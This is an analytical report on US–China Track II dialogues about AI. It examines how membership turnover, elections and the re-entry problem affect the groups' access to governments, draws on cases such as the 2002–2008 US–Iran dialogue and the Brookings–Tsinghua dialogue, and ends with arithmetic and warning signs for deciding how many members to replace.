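| Testing | Reviews of AI models for unacceptable risks | Tests through the network of AI safety institutes | Compatible methods of testing |
| International summits | Consistency with the process begun at Bletchley Park | Full participation in that process | Joint support for the summits |
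| Less sensitive cooperation | "Green lanes" for companies in healthcare, climate and business | Research on climate and healthcare | Research on healthcare, biotechnology and green technology |
| Data | Rules for permitted data flows | Good practice in labelling training data | Copyright, synthetic data and shared data sets |
| Cyberattacks | – | No malware in critical infrastructure | No attacks on AI data centres or critical infrastructure |
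| Loss of control | – | – | High-level dialogue among leading laboratories and safety experts |

The Suzhou agreement is evidence that returning members can still have new things to say. Nearly everyone there had attended the fifth round, which focused on data, business services and semiconductors, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Yet at Suzhou they made detailed proposals on AI, including the glossary and the reviews of models. Recent events had given them a new subject, as the first international AI safety summit had taken place at Bletchley Park the month before and Biden and Xi had just agreed to start official talks on AI.

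In Washington, where far more of the participants were strangers to each other, the group added proposals for a Chinese AI safety institute and for dealing with AI's growing use of electricity. These proposals were also responses to events, so the newcomers may have had little influence on them.

Cooperation on healthcare appears in all three agreements and looks like a compromise that the members no longer questioned. In 2023 they chose it as one of the least controversial areas, though they admitted that the pandemic had shown it could become sensitive. In Washington, they noted that the United States had restricted transfers of genomic and health data to China, yet proposed exchanging data for treating disease, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. In Beijing, they added biotechnology to the areas not sensitive for national security, though in the same discussion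 they listed biological risks among the main American concerns about AI security.

The members may simply have thought that healthcare was still the easiest area for cooperation. But a newcomer would have had good reason to ask how biotechnology could be both a safe area for cooperation and a leading danger.

The 2025 proposal on cyberattacks shows how an old idea can look new. The group had proposed a ban on planting malware in critical infrastructure a year earlier, and in Beijing it added a mention of AI data centres. A reader who compared only the AI sections would miss the earlier version.

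### The call for a dialogue on loss of control

The most distinctive new proposal in 2025 was for a high-level dialogue on "loss of control", meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The Beijing round was also the first of the four most recent to include Xiao Qian, Liang Zheng and Gong Ke, according to participant lists from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Xiao and Liang help lead Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, and Gong is executive director of a national institute on AI development strategy.

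There is reason to suspect that they brought the idea with them. Xiao's center was working on the term "loss of control" in its dialogue with Brookings, and published Li Qiang's paper on it two months later. Xue Lan, who directs the governance institute, had signed the IDAIS statement from Venice in September 2024, which warned that humans could lose control of advanced AI. The idea was available to the Digital Economy dialogue a year before the group acted on it, but the group did not take up the subject when it met in Washington in October 2024.

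If newcomers did make the difference, their expertise mattered more than their number. The Chinese team in Washington had a larger share of new members than the team in Beijing, but none of its members held a post dedicated to AI governance.

Still, this is one coincidence, and returning members might have made the same proposal without help. The technology had changed between the two rounds, and the participants said they made the proposal because of rapid progress, particularly in "agentic AI", systems that can carry out a series of actions on their own. The politics had also changed. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on the last day of the Beijing round, and the participants hoped that better relations would allow more official contact in 2026.

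The published agreement doesn't show who proposed what. The conveners could find out more by checking the notes and drafts from before the meeting. If the idea first appeared in a paper by Xiao, Liang or Gong, that would be much better evidence than the timing. If a returning American had already put it on the agenda, the timing would mean very little.

### Why AI expertise ages quickly

According to Katz, people commonly estimated that half of an engineer's technical information went out of date in about five years. At that rate, someone who stopped learning would still have about two-thirds of their useful knowledge after three years, but with a half-life of two years they would have only about a third. The two-year figure is illustrative, but AI almost certainly changes faster than the synthetic fibres and yarns that some of Katz's engineers worked on.

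The participants' assessments changed quickly. In October 2024, they thought that the United States and China were in the "early stages" of developing broadly capable AI. A year later, they wrote about progress towards artificial general intelligence or even superintelligence, and saw "some urgency" in agreeing on a framework for talks. An expert who prepared for Beijing by rereading the Washington agreement would have relied on an outdated assessment.

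The expertise the group needed also changed. By the Beijing round, participants thought growth in computing capacity depended less on making circuits smaller than on heat, energy, cooling and materials. A chip manufacturing specialist was still useful, but could no longer explain the main constraints without help from someone who understood power supply.

Political knowledge can go out of date just as fast. In October 2025, the participants described official contacts on the digital economy as inadequate and inconsistent. Seven months later, the two presidents agreed to launch an official AI dialogue, as Xiao and colleagues noted in their 2026 report. A delegate who knew which officials were blocking contact in 2025 would then have had to learn who was organising it.

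The members in Beijing seem to have recognised that AI was outgrowing their general agenda. They suggested a separate dialogue on AI's commercial uses, safety and trustworthiness. That would make room for more AI specialists without taking seats from the experts on trade and chips.

How long someone has taken part in a dialogue is a poor guide to how current their knowledge is. A retired official who advised on AI in 2022 may know less about current systems each year, even if they still understand how their old ministry makes decisions. Someone who works on AI every day keeps learning between rounds. Chris Meserole, for example, was probably closer to the technology after leaving Brookings for an industry body than when he helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

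## How a fixed group loses access to governments

A participant can keep up with AI and still lose the attention of policymakers. The officials they know may leave their posts. A new government may distrust anyone who was close to the last one. The participant may also grow so friendly with the other side that people at home stop believing their reports.

Organisers need to know why a participant has lost access, because each cause calls for a different response. A participant whose contacts have left their posts may only need an introduction to their successors. An introduction won't help much if the new government regards the participant as an opponent, though its officials may still read the same memo if someone else brings it. If people at home think a participant now sides with the other country, they may start to doubt the rest of the group too.

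### When officials leave

Ordinary job changes among officials reduce a participant's access slowly. If a quarter of the participant's contacts change posts each year, about 42% will still be in place after three years. The participant can make up for this by meeting new officials, and may gain access if an old contact is promoted.

An election can remove most of a delegation's political contacts at once. As an invented example, suppose each of eight delegates has a one-in-four chance of knowing someone influential in the next government. If those chances are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them does. But if all eight made their contacts through the same party and would keep or lose them together, the chance is only 25%.

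A delegation that includes people close to the opposition is less likely to lose access when the government changes. *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (Kaye, 2005) describes an Israeli participant associated with the Likud party who used Jordanian contacts from unofficial talks to arrange meetings between Benjamin Netanyahu and Jordanian officials, including Crown Prince Hassan. The Jordanians therefore already knew Netanyahu when he became prime minister in 1996.

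### The re-entry problem

Herbert Kelman, who ran the Israeli–Palestinian workshops, worried about what happened when participants went home. They had heard the other side's case and perhaps changed their minds, but their colleagues had not. If a participant presented the new view too eagerly, colleagues might conclude only that the other side had won that person over. Because of this re-entry problem, the people whose views change most in a dialogue can be the least able to pass on what they learned.

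Kelman (1993), in *Coalitions across conflict lines*, treated such a group as a coalition of people from two hostile communities who share an interest in a settlement. He thought the coalition should stay uneasy, because members who identify too closely with each other lose credibility at home. They may also forget what people at home would accept, which makes their ideas worse. So a facilitator should not try to make the participants one close-knit group.

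Members can like each other and still support their own side. The Israelis who told Palestinians in Kelman's workshop that they were loyal Zionists kept the coalition uneasy, and the Palestinians learned more from them as a result. Similarly, an American in an AI dialogue might openly defend export controls on chips while helping Chinese colleagues define an AI incident. Officials in Washington would then have less reason to think the definition was a favour to China.

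Kellen, Bekerman and Maoz (2013), in *An Easy Coalition*, tested Kelman's warning by analysing the transcript of a workshop between Jewish Israelis and Palestinians. They found, as they had expected, that the participants developed a shared identity as members of a common peace camp. This left them less able to represent the needs and claims of their own peoples, and so less able to produce ideas that their publics would accept. But the study covered only one workshop, and a transcript can't show whether anyone at home listened to the participants afterwards.

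Kelman's advice partly conflicts with the case for keeping a group together. The dinners and late-night conversations that help people trust each other also create friendships that critics can use against them. But members can keep each other's confidences without agreeing politically or seeing themselves as one group, so an uneasy coalition can still have what Kelman called "working trust."

Participants can also come under suspicion no matter how they behave. Kaye describes Egyptian-sponsored talks on nuclear issues among Egyptians, Israelis and Jordanians. Israeli officials believed Egypt was using the group to divide Israeli academics from their government, and Israel tried to persuade the United States to stop funding it. In other Middle Eastern dialogues, leaks to the media put some participants' careers at risk.

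### The US–Iran dialogue, 2002–2008

An unofficial dialogue between Americans and Iranians lost its access to government mainly on one side. The two countries had been without diplomatic relations since 1980. The United Nations Association of the USA and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a New York foundation, organised the dialogue, and a Swedish research institute hosted it as a neutral party. Each side chose its own team. The Americans included senior former diplomats with differing political views. The Iranians were mostly academics who were well connected to the government of the reformist president Mohammad Khatami.

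Slim (2010) reports in *The U.S.-Iran Track II Dialogue (2002–2008)* that a core group of Americans and Iranians attended all 14 meetings. Her review draws on the meeting reports and 11 interviews. She was an adviser to the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which had paid for the dialogue and taken part in it, so her claims about the dialogue's influence warrant some caution.

The group's main achievement was a joint paper. At first the Iranians were extremely reluctant to put anything in writing, but at the fifth meeting, in January 2004, one of them proposed that the two teams write something together. The teams discussed drafts in March and June 2005 and agreed on a final text that August. The paper set out the disagreements between the two countries and proposed a diplomatic framework modelled on the Shanghai Communiqué, the 1972 statement that helped the United States and China begin to repair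 their relations.

Both teams reported to officials at home while they were writing it. The Iranians said that their reports reached the offices of the supreme leader, the president and the foreign minister. The Americans regularly briefed the State Department, the National Security Council and Congress. Officials sent questions to the Iranians through them and received answers. One American said the group had convinced important officials that the Iranian government was not about to collapse.

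Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a hardliner, became president of Iran in the month the group finished its paper. American members discussed the text with senior State Department officials on 1 September, but the Iranian members were losing access to decision makers.

By Slim's chronology, seven of the 14 meetings took place before Ahmadinejad took office and seven afterwards. For about two years, the group kept meeting at much the same pace while one side's access to government shrank, so someone who judged the dialogue by its attendance would not have noticed the change.

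Participants on both sides noticed the problem and tried to fix it. The Iranian members tried several times to recruit prominent conservatives, who apparently thought the political risk was too great. Some may also have lacked the language skills. The American organisers repeatedly asked Iranian officials to add people with direct links to the new government, but the officials resisted. According to one of those organisers, no other Iranians were willing to work with them. The Iranian team therefore stayed the same more because of the new politics than by choice.

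Yet nearly all the American participants were invited to meetings with Ahmadinejad when he visited New York. The new government was evidently willing to talk to some Americans, so it may have objected to the Iranian intermediaries. If so, this would be a case of a government distrusting people close to its predecessor, though Slim doesn't report the officials' reasons.

In September 2007 the Iranian foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, told the organisers that Iran was suspending all Track II talks while it reviewed its strategy. DiMaggio writes in *Track II Diplomacy* that Mottaki also indicated that the Iranian group would change to reflect who now held power. Two informal meetings followed, in November 2007 and February 2008, with limited participation from both countries.

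DiMaggio, who led the Asia Society's work on Iran, wrote in 2010 that much the same reform-minded Iranians took part in the vast majority of US–Iran Track II talks under Khatami. Most had lived in the United States as students. By early 2008, hardliners had begun to accuse them of having a pro-American agenda. Most later faced censure, and some faced prosecution. After the disputed presidential election of 2009, the authorities increased pressure on them and restricted their travel. Some professors lost rank or all their teaching duties.

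These people may have come under suspicion because they already had ties to the United States and favoured better relations, rather than because of the meetings. Their opponents gained power and then used the meetings against them. This may therefore not be an extreme case of the re-entry problem, and more visible disagreement with the Americans might not have protected them.

No new core group replaced the reformists. American organisers instead had occasional contacts with conservative officials and advisers, usually connected to the president's office, the foreign ministry or the Supreme National Security Council. Many had fought in the Iran–Iraq War. These conservatives could reach their government, as the reformists no longer could, but most had met few Americans and lacked the close relationships the reformists had built with them.

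In 2008 Pugwash held four meetings between serving Iranian officials and former American officials. Slim thought this group might represent Iranian conservatives better than the earlier dialogue had, but that it lacked that dialogue's high-level access.

The earlier group's American members still had access in Washington, but they also turned to the public. In 2008 and 2009, three of them published articles about a diplomatic solution to the nuclear dispute. They wrote the articles on their own initiative, without discussing them as a group with the Iranians.

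Slim also saw a risk in the foundation's unusual role as both funder and participant, which may make it hard for a funder to stop paying when the group loses its access. She recommended that funders keep asking whether participants still have influence, and argued that nobody should be automatically entitled to a seat. Those are useful rules, but in this case the organisers knew the participants had lost influence and still couldn't recruit anyone better placed.

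### How results travelled beyond the participants

Most organisers hope that well-connected participants will carry ideas to their governments. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, examined how this worked in 79 unofficial projects between Israelis and Palestinians from 1992 to 2004. They also held interviews and group discussions with 39 practitioners about their methods.

The practitioners used "insider" strategies, aimed at decision makers and their advisers, and "outsider" strategies, aimed at public opinion through the media, polls and peace campaigns. The most popular insider strategy was to choose the "right" participants, often a mix of politically influential people and experts. But most organisers had only a vague idea of what those people would do after the meetings, and few showed much interest in how officials made decisions.

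A fixed group that can reach the government only through its members' personal contacts has no alternative when those contacts leave their posts.

More active methods worked better. Çuhadar and Dayton thought the most direct were contacting official negotiators and mediators, or moving participants into the official talks. An Israeli organisation that had run a dialogue on Jerusalem lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000, and the mediators tried out some of its ideas in the negotiations. But an earlier study by Çuhadar had found that even with such contact, ideas affected the outcome only if the leaders and negotiators were open to outside information.

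When official negotiations broke down, organisers less often limited projects to elites or professionals. Between the Oslo Accords and the start of the second Palestinian uprising in 2000, 32 of 44 projects involved only these groups, compared with ten of 25 afterwards. Projects aimed at a specific political outcome fell from 28 to nine. The later period was shorter, which explains some of the drop in numbers but not the change in who took part.

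The organisers of the Geneva Initiative, in which prominent Israelis and Palestinians drew up a peace plan, first tried to influence insiders. When officials would not back the plan, they concentrated on winning public support. The three American authors did roughly the same over Iran. Appealing to the public gives an out-of-favour group another audience, but only where its members can safely argue about policy in public, and it may make the government trust them even less.

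Nearly half of the practitioners worried about inviting the "usual suspects", the same people who kept attending, most of whom already favoured peace. Several practitioners wanted to bring in emerging political figures or people with more extreme views. These people might have contacts that the regulars lacked, but they can be hard to recruit, as the Iranian members' failure to recruit conservatives shows.

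Most of this evidence comes from organisers' accounts of their own work, so it is a better guide to what they tried than to what succeeded. Çuhadar and Dayton warn that nobody has tested the practitioners' beliefs about which methods work, and they did not compare groups that kept their members with groups that changed them.

Kaye found a related difficulty in security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia. Some had the "wrong" participants, who only repeated familiar positions and were often officials afraid of censure at home. Others had the "right" participants, who could explain their country's views and listen to the other side's, but often had little influence on policy and did not represent mainstream opinion.

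Participants who were close to their governments could also be too cautious to offer anything new. An organiser may therefore have to choose between people who can reach a minister and people who have something new to say. A fixed group keeps the mix its organiser chose at the start, even though an election can suddenly make some members' contacts much more or less useful.

In the regions Kaye studied, participants had no formal channel for briefing officials and relied on personal connections. One Jordanian told her that he had briefed as many as 50 officials, and much of that access would probably disappear if he left the dialogue. Ideas also needed what Kaye calls a policy "mentor", an official willing to adopt them and powerful enough to act. A group can therefore lose its influence when its mentor leaves office, even if it has briefed many other officials.

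### American AI groups after January 2025

American participants in AI dialogues faced a change of government when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. There is good evidence that their groups continued afterward, but much less evidence about whom they reached in the new administration.

All but one of the Americans at the Digital Economy dialogue in Beijing in October 2025 had also attended its last round under Joe Biden. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a speech to the dialogue's American convener in November 2026, so that organisation had direct contact with one of the officials who mattered most. But he may not have read the dialogue's recommendations or met its participants.

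The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has continued through two changes of president, and it held three more rounds between January 2025 and June 2026, about its usual pace. But the US–Iran dialogue also kept up its pace after 2005, so regular meetings are weak evidence of access.

Colin Kahl, who led the American team in January 2025, had served under Biden, but that doesn't show how Trump's officials treated him or the dialogue. Some former officials keep contacts in both parties, and many career civil servants stay when the president changes.

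In a July 2026 Brookings podcast, Ryan Hass said he had heard scepticism about Track II both in government and after leaving it. R. David Edelman answered that busy officials don't have time to write 50-page studies and depend on outside experts to suggest directions. He added that governments can pick up an idea from a Track II group with "total deniability". He admitted that such a group could never claim more access than official negotiators, but hoped it could contribute better ideas.

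Neither of them described briefing the Trump administration, but this is weak evidence that no briefing took place, because participants have good reasons to be discreet about such meetings. If an official privately borrowed a definition from a group led by a political opponent, neither side would gain much by announcing it. Outsiders may therefore have the most trouble finding the transfers that would best show a group can survive a change of government.

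The subjects of the official talks also don't show whether unofficial groups influenced governments. Those groups had discussed AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, but so had many other people, and governments had their own reasons to worry about both.

Former officials have also argued publicly for the talks. In July 2026, Chow reported that some of them said AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. In Çuhadar and Dayton's terms, this is an outsider strategy. It also reduces the re-entry problem, since people who stress what the United States would learn are harder to dismiss as friends of Beijing. Edelman's remark that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than trust helps at home in the same way.

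Participants can lose access even when their contacts stay in office, if the government gives the subject to another department. That may have happened to the Brookings–Tsinghua team when the Treasury took the lead in the September talks.

### The standing of Chinese members

Xi Jinping remained in power throughout, so Chinese participants did not face the same kind of change. But officials below him can still change jobs, and scholars can lose favour without a public announcement.

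Xiao Qian was still a leading Chinese participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in 2026, when she appeared on stage with Edelman at the United Nations conference in Geneva. She had kept a public role in the dialogue for nearly seven years, but that doesn't show how much attention any ministry paid to her advice.

Her own statements don't answer that question. At a Brookings webinar in January 2025, she said scholars should study the risks of military AI in advance because governments might not be ready to discuss them directly. She also said new sanctions made the dialogue more difficult. Both remarks concern relations between the two countries, not the group's standing in Beijing.

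The Tsinghua center's large pool of experts gives it some protection. If one member lost favour, the center could send another who already knew the work, without having to explain the change. But this also makes absences on the Chinese side even harder for outsiders to interpret.

A drop in the rank of delegates can sometimes suggest that a group is losing access to its government, as it did when a more junior Chinese delegation came to the last round of the US–China nuclear dialogue before its suspension. Participants in AI dialogues could watch for a similar change over several rounds, though a junior expert may know more about current AI systems than a retired general.

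### Waiting for a return to office

A government may lose interest in a group for a few years and then need it again. If the organisers have replaced everyone by then, they may have removed the people the next government would trust. In the Soviet Union, scientists with little influence under Brezhnev became Gorbachev's advisers. DiMaggio reported that several Americans who had joined Track II talks with Iran held important posts in the Obama administration.

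Kaye gives the example of an unofficial dialogue between India and Bangladesh. One participant, I. K. Gujral, later became India's foreign minister and then prime minister. S. A. M. S. Kibria, who had attended the first two rounds for Bangladesh, became its finance minister. Their moves into government helped the two countries settle a long dispute over the Ganges waters. Such direct influence is rare in South Asia, though, and people remember the participants who became ministers better than those who never returned to office.

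Even the US–Iran contacts look less wasted over a longer period. DiMaggio names Tehran's Center for Strategic Research as one of the institutes that convened Track II meetings under Khatami. Hassan Rouhani, who headed the center at the time, became president of Iran in 2013 and appointed Mohammad Javad Zarif as foreign minister. Zarif had been Iran's ambassador to the United Nations from 2002 to 2007, when the American organisers regularly briefed the ambassador. In 2015, Iran reached a nuclear agreement with the United States and five other powers.

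This doesn't show that the dialogue helped produce the agreement. Sanctions and official diplomacy, some of it secret, are more obvious causes. Zarif was an official whom the organisers briefed, not a member of the core group, so his return is a better argument for keeping in touch with officials who leave their posts than for giving the same delegates permanent seats.

Waiting for a friendlier government is also risky. Khatami's allies were out of power for eight years, and during that time the Iranian government punished some of the people an organiser might have wanted to keep. Waiting works only if the current government lets members travel and meet foreigners.

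Slim reported that organisers could pause a dialogue or leave more time between meetings instead of ending it. One interviewee wanted to keep the dialogue's infrastructure ready in case the politics changed. This would let organisers preserve contacts without pretending that the group still had influence.

Keeping the same participants works less well for AI than for an old diplomatic dispute. An American delegate who loses access after an election may have to wait at least four years for another change of government. By then, they might know the new officials well but have little current advice to give them, unless they have kept up with the technology.

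## Replacing members without losing what the group has built

If an organiser replaces a few people at each round, those who stay can teach the newcomers what the group has already worked out. The organiser can use arithmetic to help decide how many people to replace.

### Twelve people a side

Suppose each side sends 12 people, which makes 144 cross-national pairs. If each side replaces three people before the next round, nine return on each side, so 81 (9 × 9) of the 144 pairs at that round have met before.

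| Replaced on each side per round | Acquainted pairs | Average stay, in rounds | Average stay of the other eight if four never leave | Acquainted pairs among those eight a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 (84%) | 12 | 8 | 49 of 64 (77%) |
| 3 | 81 (56%) | 4 | 2.7 | 25 of 64 (39%) |
| 4 | 64 (44%) | 3 | 2 | 16 of 64 (25%) |
| 6 | 36 (25%) | 2 | 1.3 | 4 of 64 (6%) |

If a side replaces the same share r of its members at each round, members stay for 1/r rounds on average. A side that replaces three of its 12 members each round therefore keeps people for an average of four rounds. That is two years if the dialogue meets twice a year and four years if it meets annually, so an annual dialogue on a fast-changing subject may need to replace more people each time.

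The last two columns assume that each side keeps a core of four and makes all its replacements among the other eight. The total number of acquainted pairs stays the same, because nine people still return on each side. But the other eight leave sooner, and fewer of them know each other.

In exchange, the group retains its shared experience for longer. If each side picks its three leavers at random, only about 14 of the original 144 pairs remain after four rounds of replacement, compared with about 27 if there is a protected core. After eight rounds, one or two pairs remain without a core and 17 or 18 with one.

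An organiser can also protect the core without shortening anyone else's stay by replacing fewer people. If a quarter of the other eight on each side leave each time, ten people return on each side and 100 of the 144 pairs (69%) are acquainted. Each side then gets two newcomers instead of three.

### A permanent core and staggered terms

The Digital Economy dialogue, with its core group of seven people a side, already resembles a group with a permanent core and rotating specialists, whether or not its conveners intended this. This arrangement preserves the longest relationships and the knowledge of why the group made its earlier compromises. But it also gives core members a lot of influence over the agenda and invitations. Specialists who expect to come only once or twice also have less reason to take risks with the others.

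With staggered terms, everyone serves for the same number of rounds, but the terms end at different times. If a term is four rounds, three of the 12 seats on each side come free after each round. The US Senate staggers its terms the same way, with about a third of its seats up for election every two years. Fixed terms also spare the organiser from having to ask individual members, such as a retired ambassador, to leave.

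Staggering replacements lowers the average number of acquainted pairs. A group that replaced all 24 people every four rounds would have no acquainted pairs in the first round after each replacement and 144 in each of the other three. That averages 108, compared with a steady 81 under staggered terms. But with full replacement, nobody in the room at that first round would remember anything the group had done.

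Another drawback of fixed terms is that a delegate who knows this is their last round has less to lose by breaking a confidence. The organiser can reduce that problem by letting former members return after a gap. The nearest precedent for fixed terms is the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, which rotated its co-chairs and put time limits on its study groups, though neither is the same as limiting how long ordinary members serve.

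### Attending before taking a seat

Deputies can learn by watching the members they will replace. If each side brings three deputies to a round and they take over three seats at the next, everyone at the next round will have been in the room before. All 144 pairs would then count as acquainted. That count overstates what people gain by sitting and listening, although silent observers did learn a good deal in the experiments with paper figures. Some Pugwash participants and the officers from China's missile force entered their dialogues in much the same way.

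The extra seats cost money. According to Founders Pledge, a dialogue session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, or roughly $4,000 to $12,500 per person for a group of 24. Six deputies would add $25,000 to $75,000 if costs rose in proportion. Members may also say less in front of six silent strangers. And a member who picks their own deputy may pick someone who thinks the same way, which loses much of the benefit of bringing in a newcomer.

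Working groups between rounds are cheaper and give newcomers something to do. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams founded their terminology group at the seventh round. It first met by video on 10 August 2023, according to CISS, the Tsinghua center that co-hosts the dialogue. CISS (2023) reported that at the second meeting, on 19 September, the experts discussed 25 terms that both sides had proposed, as well as the Milan round ten days later.

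Dong Ting, who joined through this group that September, was moderating the session on terms in Bali by June 2024 with Jackie Kerr of the US National Defense University, according to CISS (2024). Nine months is quick for a newcomer to become a moderator, but Dong worked for the host institute and had already heard a lot about the project from colleagues. A working group also takes staff time, and members who meet only on video to discuss definitions may not learn much about each other.

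One side can prepare its own people in the same way. In January 2026, a few weeks before a round in Munich, CISS held a forum on AI and international security at which speakers discussed arms control. Such a meeting can bring newcomers up to date, but it doesn't introduce them to the Americans.

Programmes for younger members take longer to produce results. By its fifth year, the Pacific Forum's programme had supplied one delegate to the Asia-Pacific council's governing committee. Such a programme gives the organiser people who know the subject and have met their counterparts, but it can become a separate group if the older members never give up any seats. Members of CISS's youth group took part in a US–China forum in Hong Kong in 2025, though that is still far short of a seat in the AI dialogue. In AI, however, younger people may be useful before they become senior, because some already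 know more about current systems than the veterans do.

### Guests and written records

An organiser who needs an expert for one afternoon can invite a guest without giving up a permanent seat. Xu and Sun complained in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (June 2024) that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI came from foreign policy and the military, with few technical experts or people from industry. Sun Chenghao knew one of these groups firsthand, since he works at the Tsinghua center and spoke at its Bali round less than two weeks later.

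Michael Sellitto, who led work on geopolitics and security at the AI company Anthropic, moderated a session on military uses of AI in Milan in September 2023. More than 30 team members and guests attended that round, according to CISS (2023). Sellitto then spoke in two sessions in Bali. The organisers may have regarded him as a guest or as a member, but in either case one invitation can serve as a trial for later ones.

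Guests bring current knowledge but leave before anyone has much reason to trust them, and members may be more careful around them. The organiser can limit the most sensitive session to members. Xiao and Zhu reported that Brookings and the Tsinghua center also invited official observers. Observers give officials a direct view of the talks, though a delegate may hesitate to criticise government policy in front of them.

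Written records help newcomers who missed the earlier rounds. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams now have glossaries and reports. Chris Meserole recalled at the Brookings webinar that they had published nothing for the first few years so that people could speak without pressure, though experts from both institutes presented some preliminary results in December 2020, 14 months after the first round. Until then, new members had to rely on private notes and their colleagues' memories.

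The most useful record for a newcomer would probably be a private list of the wordings the group tried and dropped, the objections to them and the questions still open. It wouldn't need to include who said what. Founders Pledge notes that good organisers may debrief participants after a meeting to guard against disinformation, and those conversations could also provide material for the record. But a leak would expose years of discussion at once. Each side might prefer to keep its own record and have a departing member go through it with their successor, who can ask about anything unclear.

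### From John Allen to Colin Kahl

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued after suddenly losing its American chair, John Allen. Allen, a retired general and the president of Brookings, had started the project with Fu Ying. Both spoke as chairs at the sixth round on 7 April 2022 (CISS, 2022).

Two months later, on 8 June, Brookings placed Allen on leave (Brookings, 2022). He resigned on 12 June during a federal investigation into whether he had illegally lobbied for Qatar (Suderman and Mustian, 2022, *Brookings president resigns amid FBI probe on secret lobbying for Qatar*). The investigation was unrelated to the dialogue and ended without charges.

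Kahl, who had recently left the Pentagon, gave a speech at the eighth round in Milan on 29 September 2023. He later said how long he had led the American delegation, which suggests that he took over around that time. It is unclear who led the Americans at the seventh round, which took place sometime in the gap before then.

The dialogue slowed during the change. The first six rounds were about six months apart on average, but nearly 18 months passed between the sixth and the eighth. There were only three rounds in 2022 and 2023 together, which doesn't quite match Xiao and Zhu's statement that the teams kept up two rounds a year even when relations were at their worst. Allen's departure may have caused some of the delay, but so may tensions between the two governments, including a crisis over Taiwan in August 2022. The pace picked up after Milan, with six more rounds by February 2026.

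The two institutes remained the hosts, and the Minderoo Foundation still supported the project. In Milan, the experts again compared definitions and worked through imaginary incidents, as they had in April 2022.

Several people also stayed. Ryan Hass was the American project lead in April 2022 and was still speaking for the dialogue on the Brookings podcast in July 2026. Meserole closed the Milan round with Zhu Qichao, the Chinese project lead from 2022. R. David Edelman, Xiao Qian and Liu Chong, a researcher at a Chinese state institute, took part both before and after the change. At least three people on each side therefore stayed, forming at least nine American-Chinese pairs who could have known each other throughout.

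The main Chinese speaker also changed, but less abruptly. Fu spoke in April 2022. Chen Qi, a deputy director of the Tsinghua center, closed the Bali round with Kahl in 2024, and Da Wei, the center's director, spoke alongside Kahl in Dubai in November 2025, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

The dialogue probably survived because people other than the chairs ran it from day to day. It lost a founder and prominent public figure when Allen resigned, but the project leads still knew the agenda and their counterparts. An organiser could deliberately separate the two jobs and try not to replace the chair and the project lead at the same time. This is only one case, though, and the result might have been different if the funder had withdrawn too.

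Kahl's arrival also fits Founders Pledge's suggestion to bring in political appointees who have just lost their jobs, since they know how the government has been working. Founders Pledge also thinks some Track II dialogues lean slightly to the left and recommends supporting ones with right-leaning participants.

The group has also grown. More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round in Munich, according to CISS (2026), compared with more than 30 at most earlier rounds. Growth lets an organiser add newcomers without dropping anyone, at least until the meeting becomes too large for people to talk properly.

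### Contact points that survive an election

Even a dialogue that keeps the right members needs someone in government who expects to hear from them. In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), participants in the Beijing round recommended "continuity, contact points, and problem-solving frameworks" that survive both political transitions and bureaucratic change.

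They made this recommendation in a discussion of official talks, so they were mainly asking the governments to change their own arrangements. They also wanted Track II groups to have formal links to the official talks they expected in 2026. They suggested that dialogues include AI companies and telecommunications operators, whose experts don't lose their jobs when a president leaves office.

They didn't explain how to create such contact points. The dialogue could send its reports to a named office instead of a friendly official, and get to know at least two people there. If each has a one-in-four chance of moving in a given year, independently of the other, the chance of losing both that year is about 6%. This calculation doesn't hold after an election if both are political appointees, so at least one should be a career official. An office can also file a report without reading it, so the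 dialogue would still need someone in government who cares about the subject.

### When the other side chooses its own team

When each side picks its own delegates, no single organiser can control the number of acquainted pairs. If one side replaces six of its 12 people, at most 72 acquainted pairs (50%) remain, even if the other side keeps its whole team. If each side replaced three people instead, 81 pairs would remain.

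This happened at the Digital Economy dialogue's Washington round, where turnover on the Chinese side would have limited the share of acquainted pairs to 40% even if every American had come back. The Safe AI Forum has more control over IDAIS because it runs the series alone, without national teams, though it still can't make anyone accept an invitation.

The two organisers can at least coordinate replacements. Xiao and Zhu report that Brookings and the Tsinghua center agreed on participants, venues and topics "through friendly consultations". Organisers could use such consultations to set a rough limit on how many people each side replaces and to give early notice of who is leaving.

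Early notice matters most for people who work closely together, such as the two moderators of a session on terms. If each side replaces three of its 12 people at random, there is a one-in-16 chance that both members of a given pair leave at once. With 12 such pairs, both would leave at once in some pair about three times every four rounds. If the organisers compare names beforehand, they can usually arrange for one of the two to stay and brief the successor.

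Sometimes the other organiser cannot send the same participant, for example because a government has denied a visa. A convener who knows the reason can ask for that person again next time instead of treating the absence as a resignation.

### Signs that a group is too closed or too fluid

Organisers can watch for trouble using the participant lists, the drafts and what happens in the room.

| What to check | Too closed | Too fluid |
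|---|---|---|
| Participant list | The median time since members first attended rises by about a year every year | Most cross-national pairs are strangers for two rounds in a row |
| Draft agreement | Members carry over old paragraphs and nobody proposes a change | Nobody present can explain why an old paragraph has its wording |
| Discussion of terms | Guests keep having to ask what members mean | Members spend the first session on definitions they settled earlier |
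| Expertise | The same person answers every question on a subject and nobody checks the answers | Work promised at the last round lapses because the person who promised it has gone |
| Manner of speaking | Members can state the other side's reply before hearing it | Delegates go back to reading out prepared positions |
| Government contacts | Members brief the same few officials every year, and some have left their posts | Officials don't know whom to ask about the dialogue |

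Nobody has tested whether these signs predict that a dialogue will fail, and each can have another cause. For example, delegates may read out prepared positions because their government has told them to. New members are often the best people to ask, because they haven't yet learned to ignore what puzzles them.

If several signs suggest for two or three rounds that a group is too closed or too fluid, the organiser has good reason to change the number of replacements. If it is too closed, the organiser could replace one or two more people on each side next time. If it is too fluid, the organiser could first invite former members back, since they already know some of the people and don't need to learn the group's terms from scratch.
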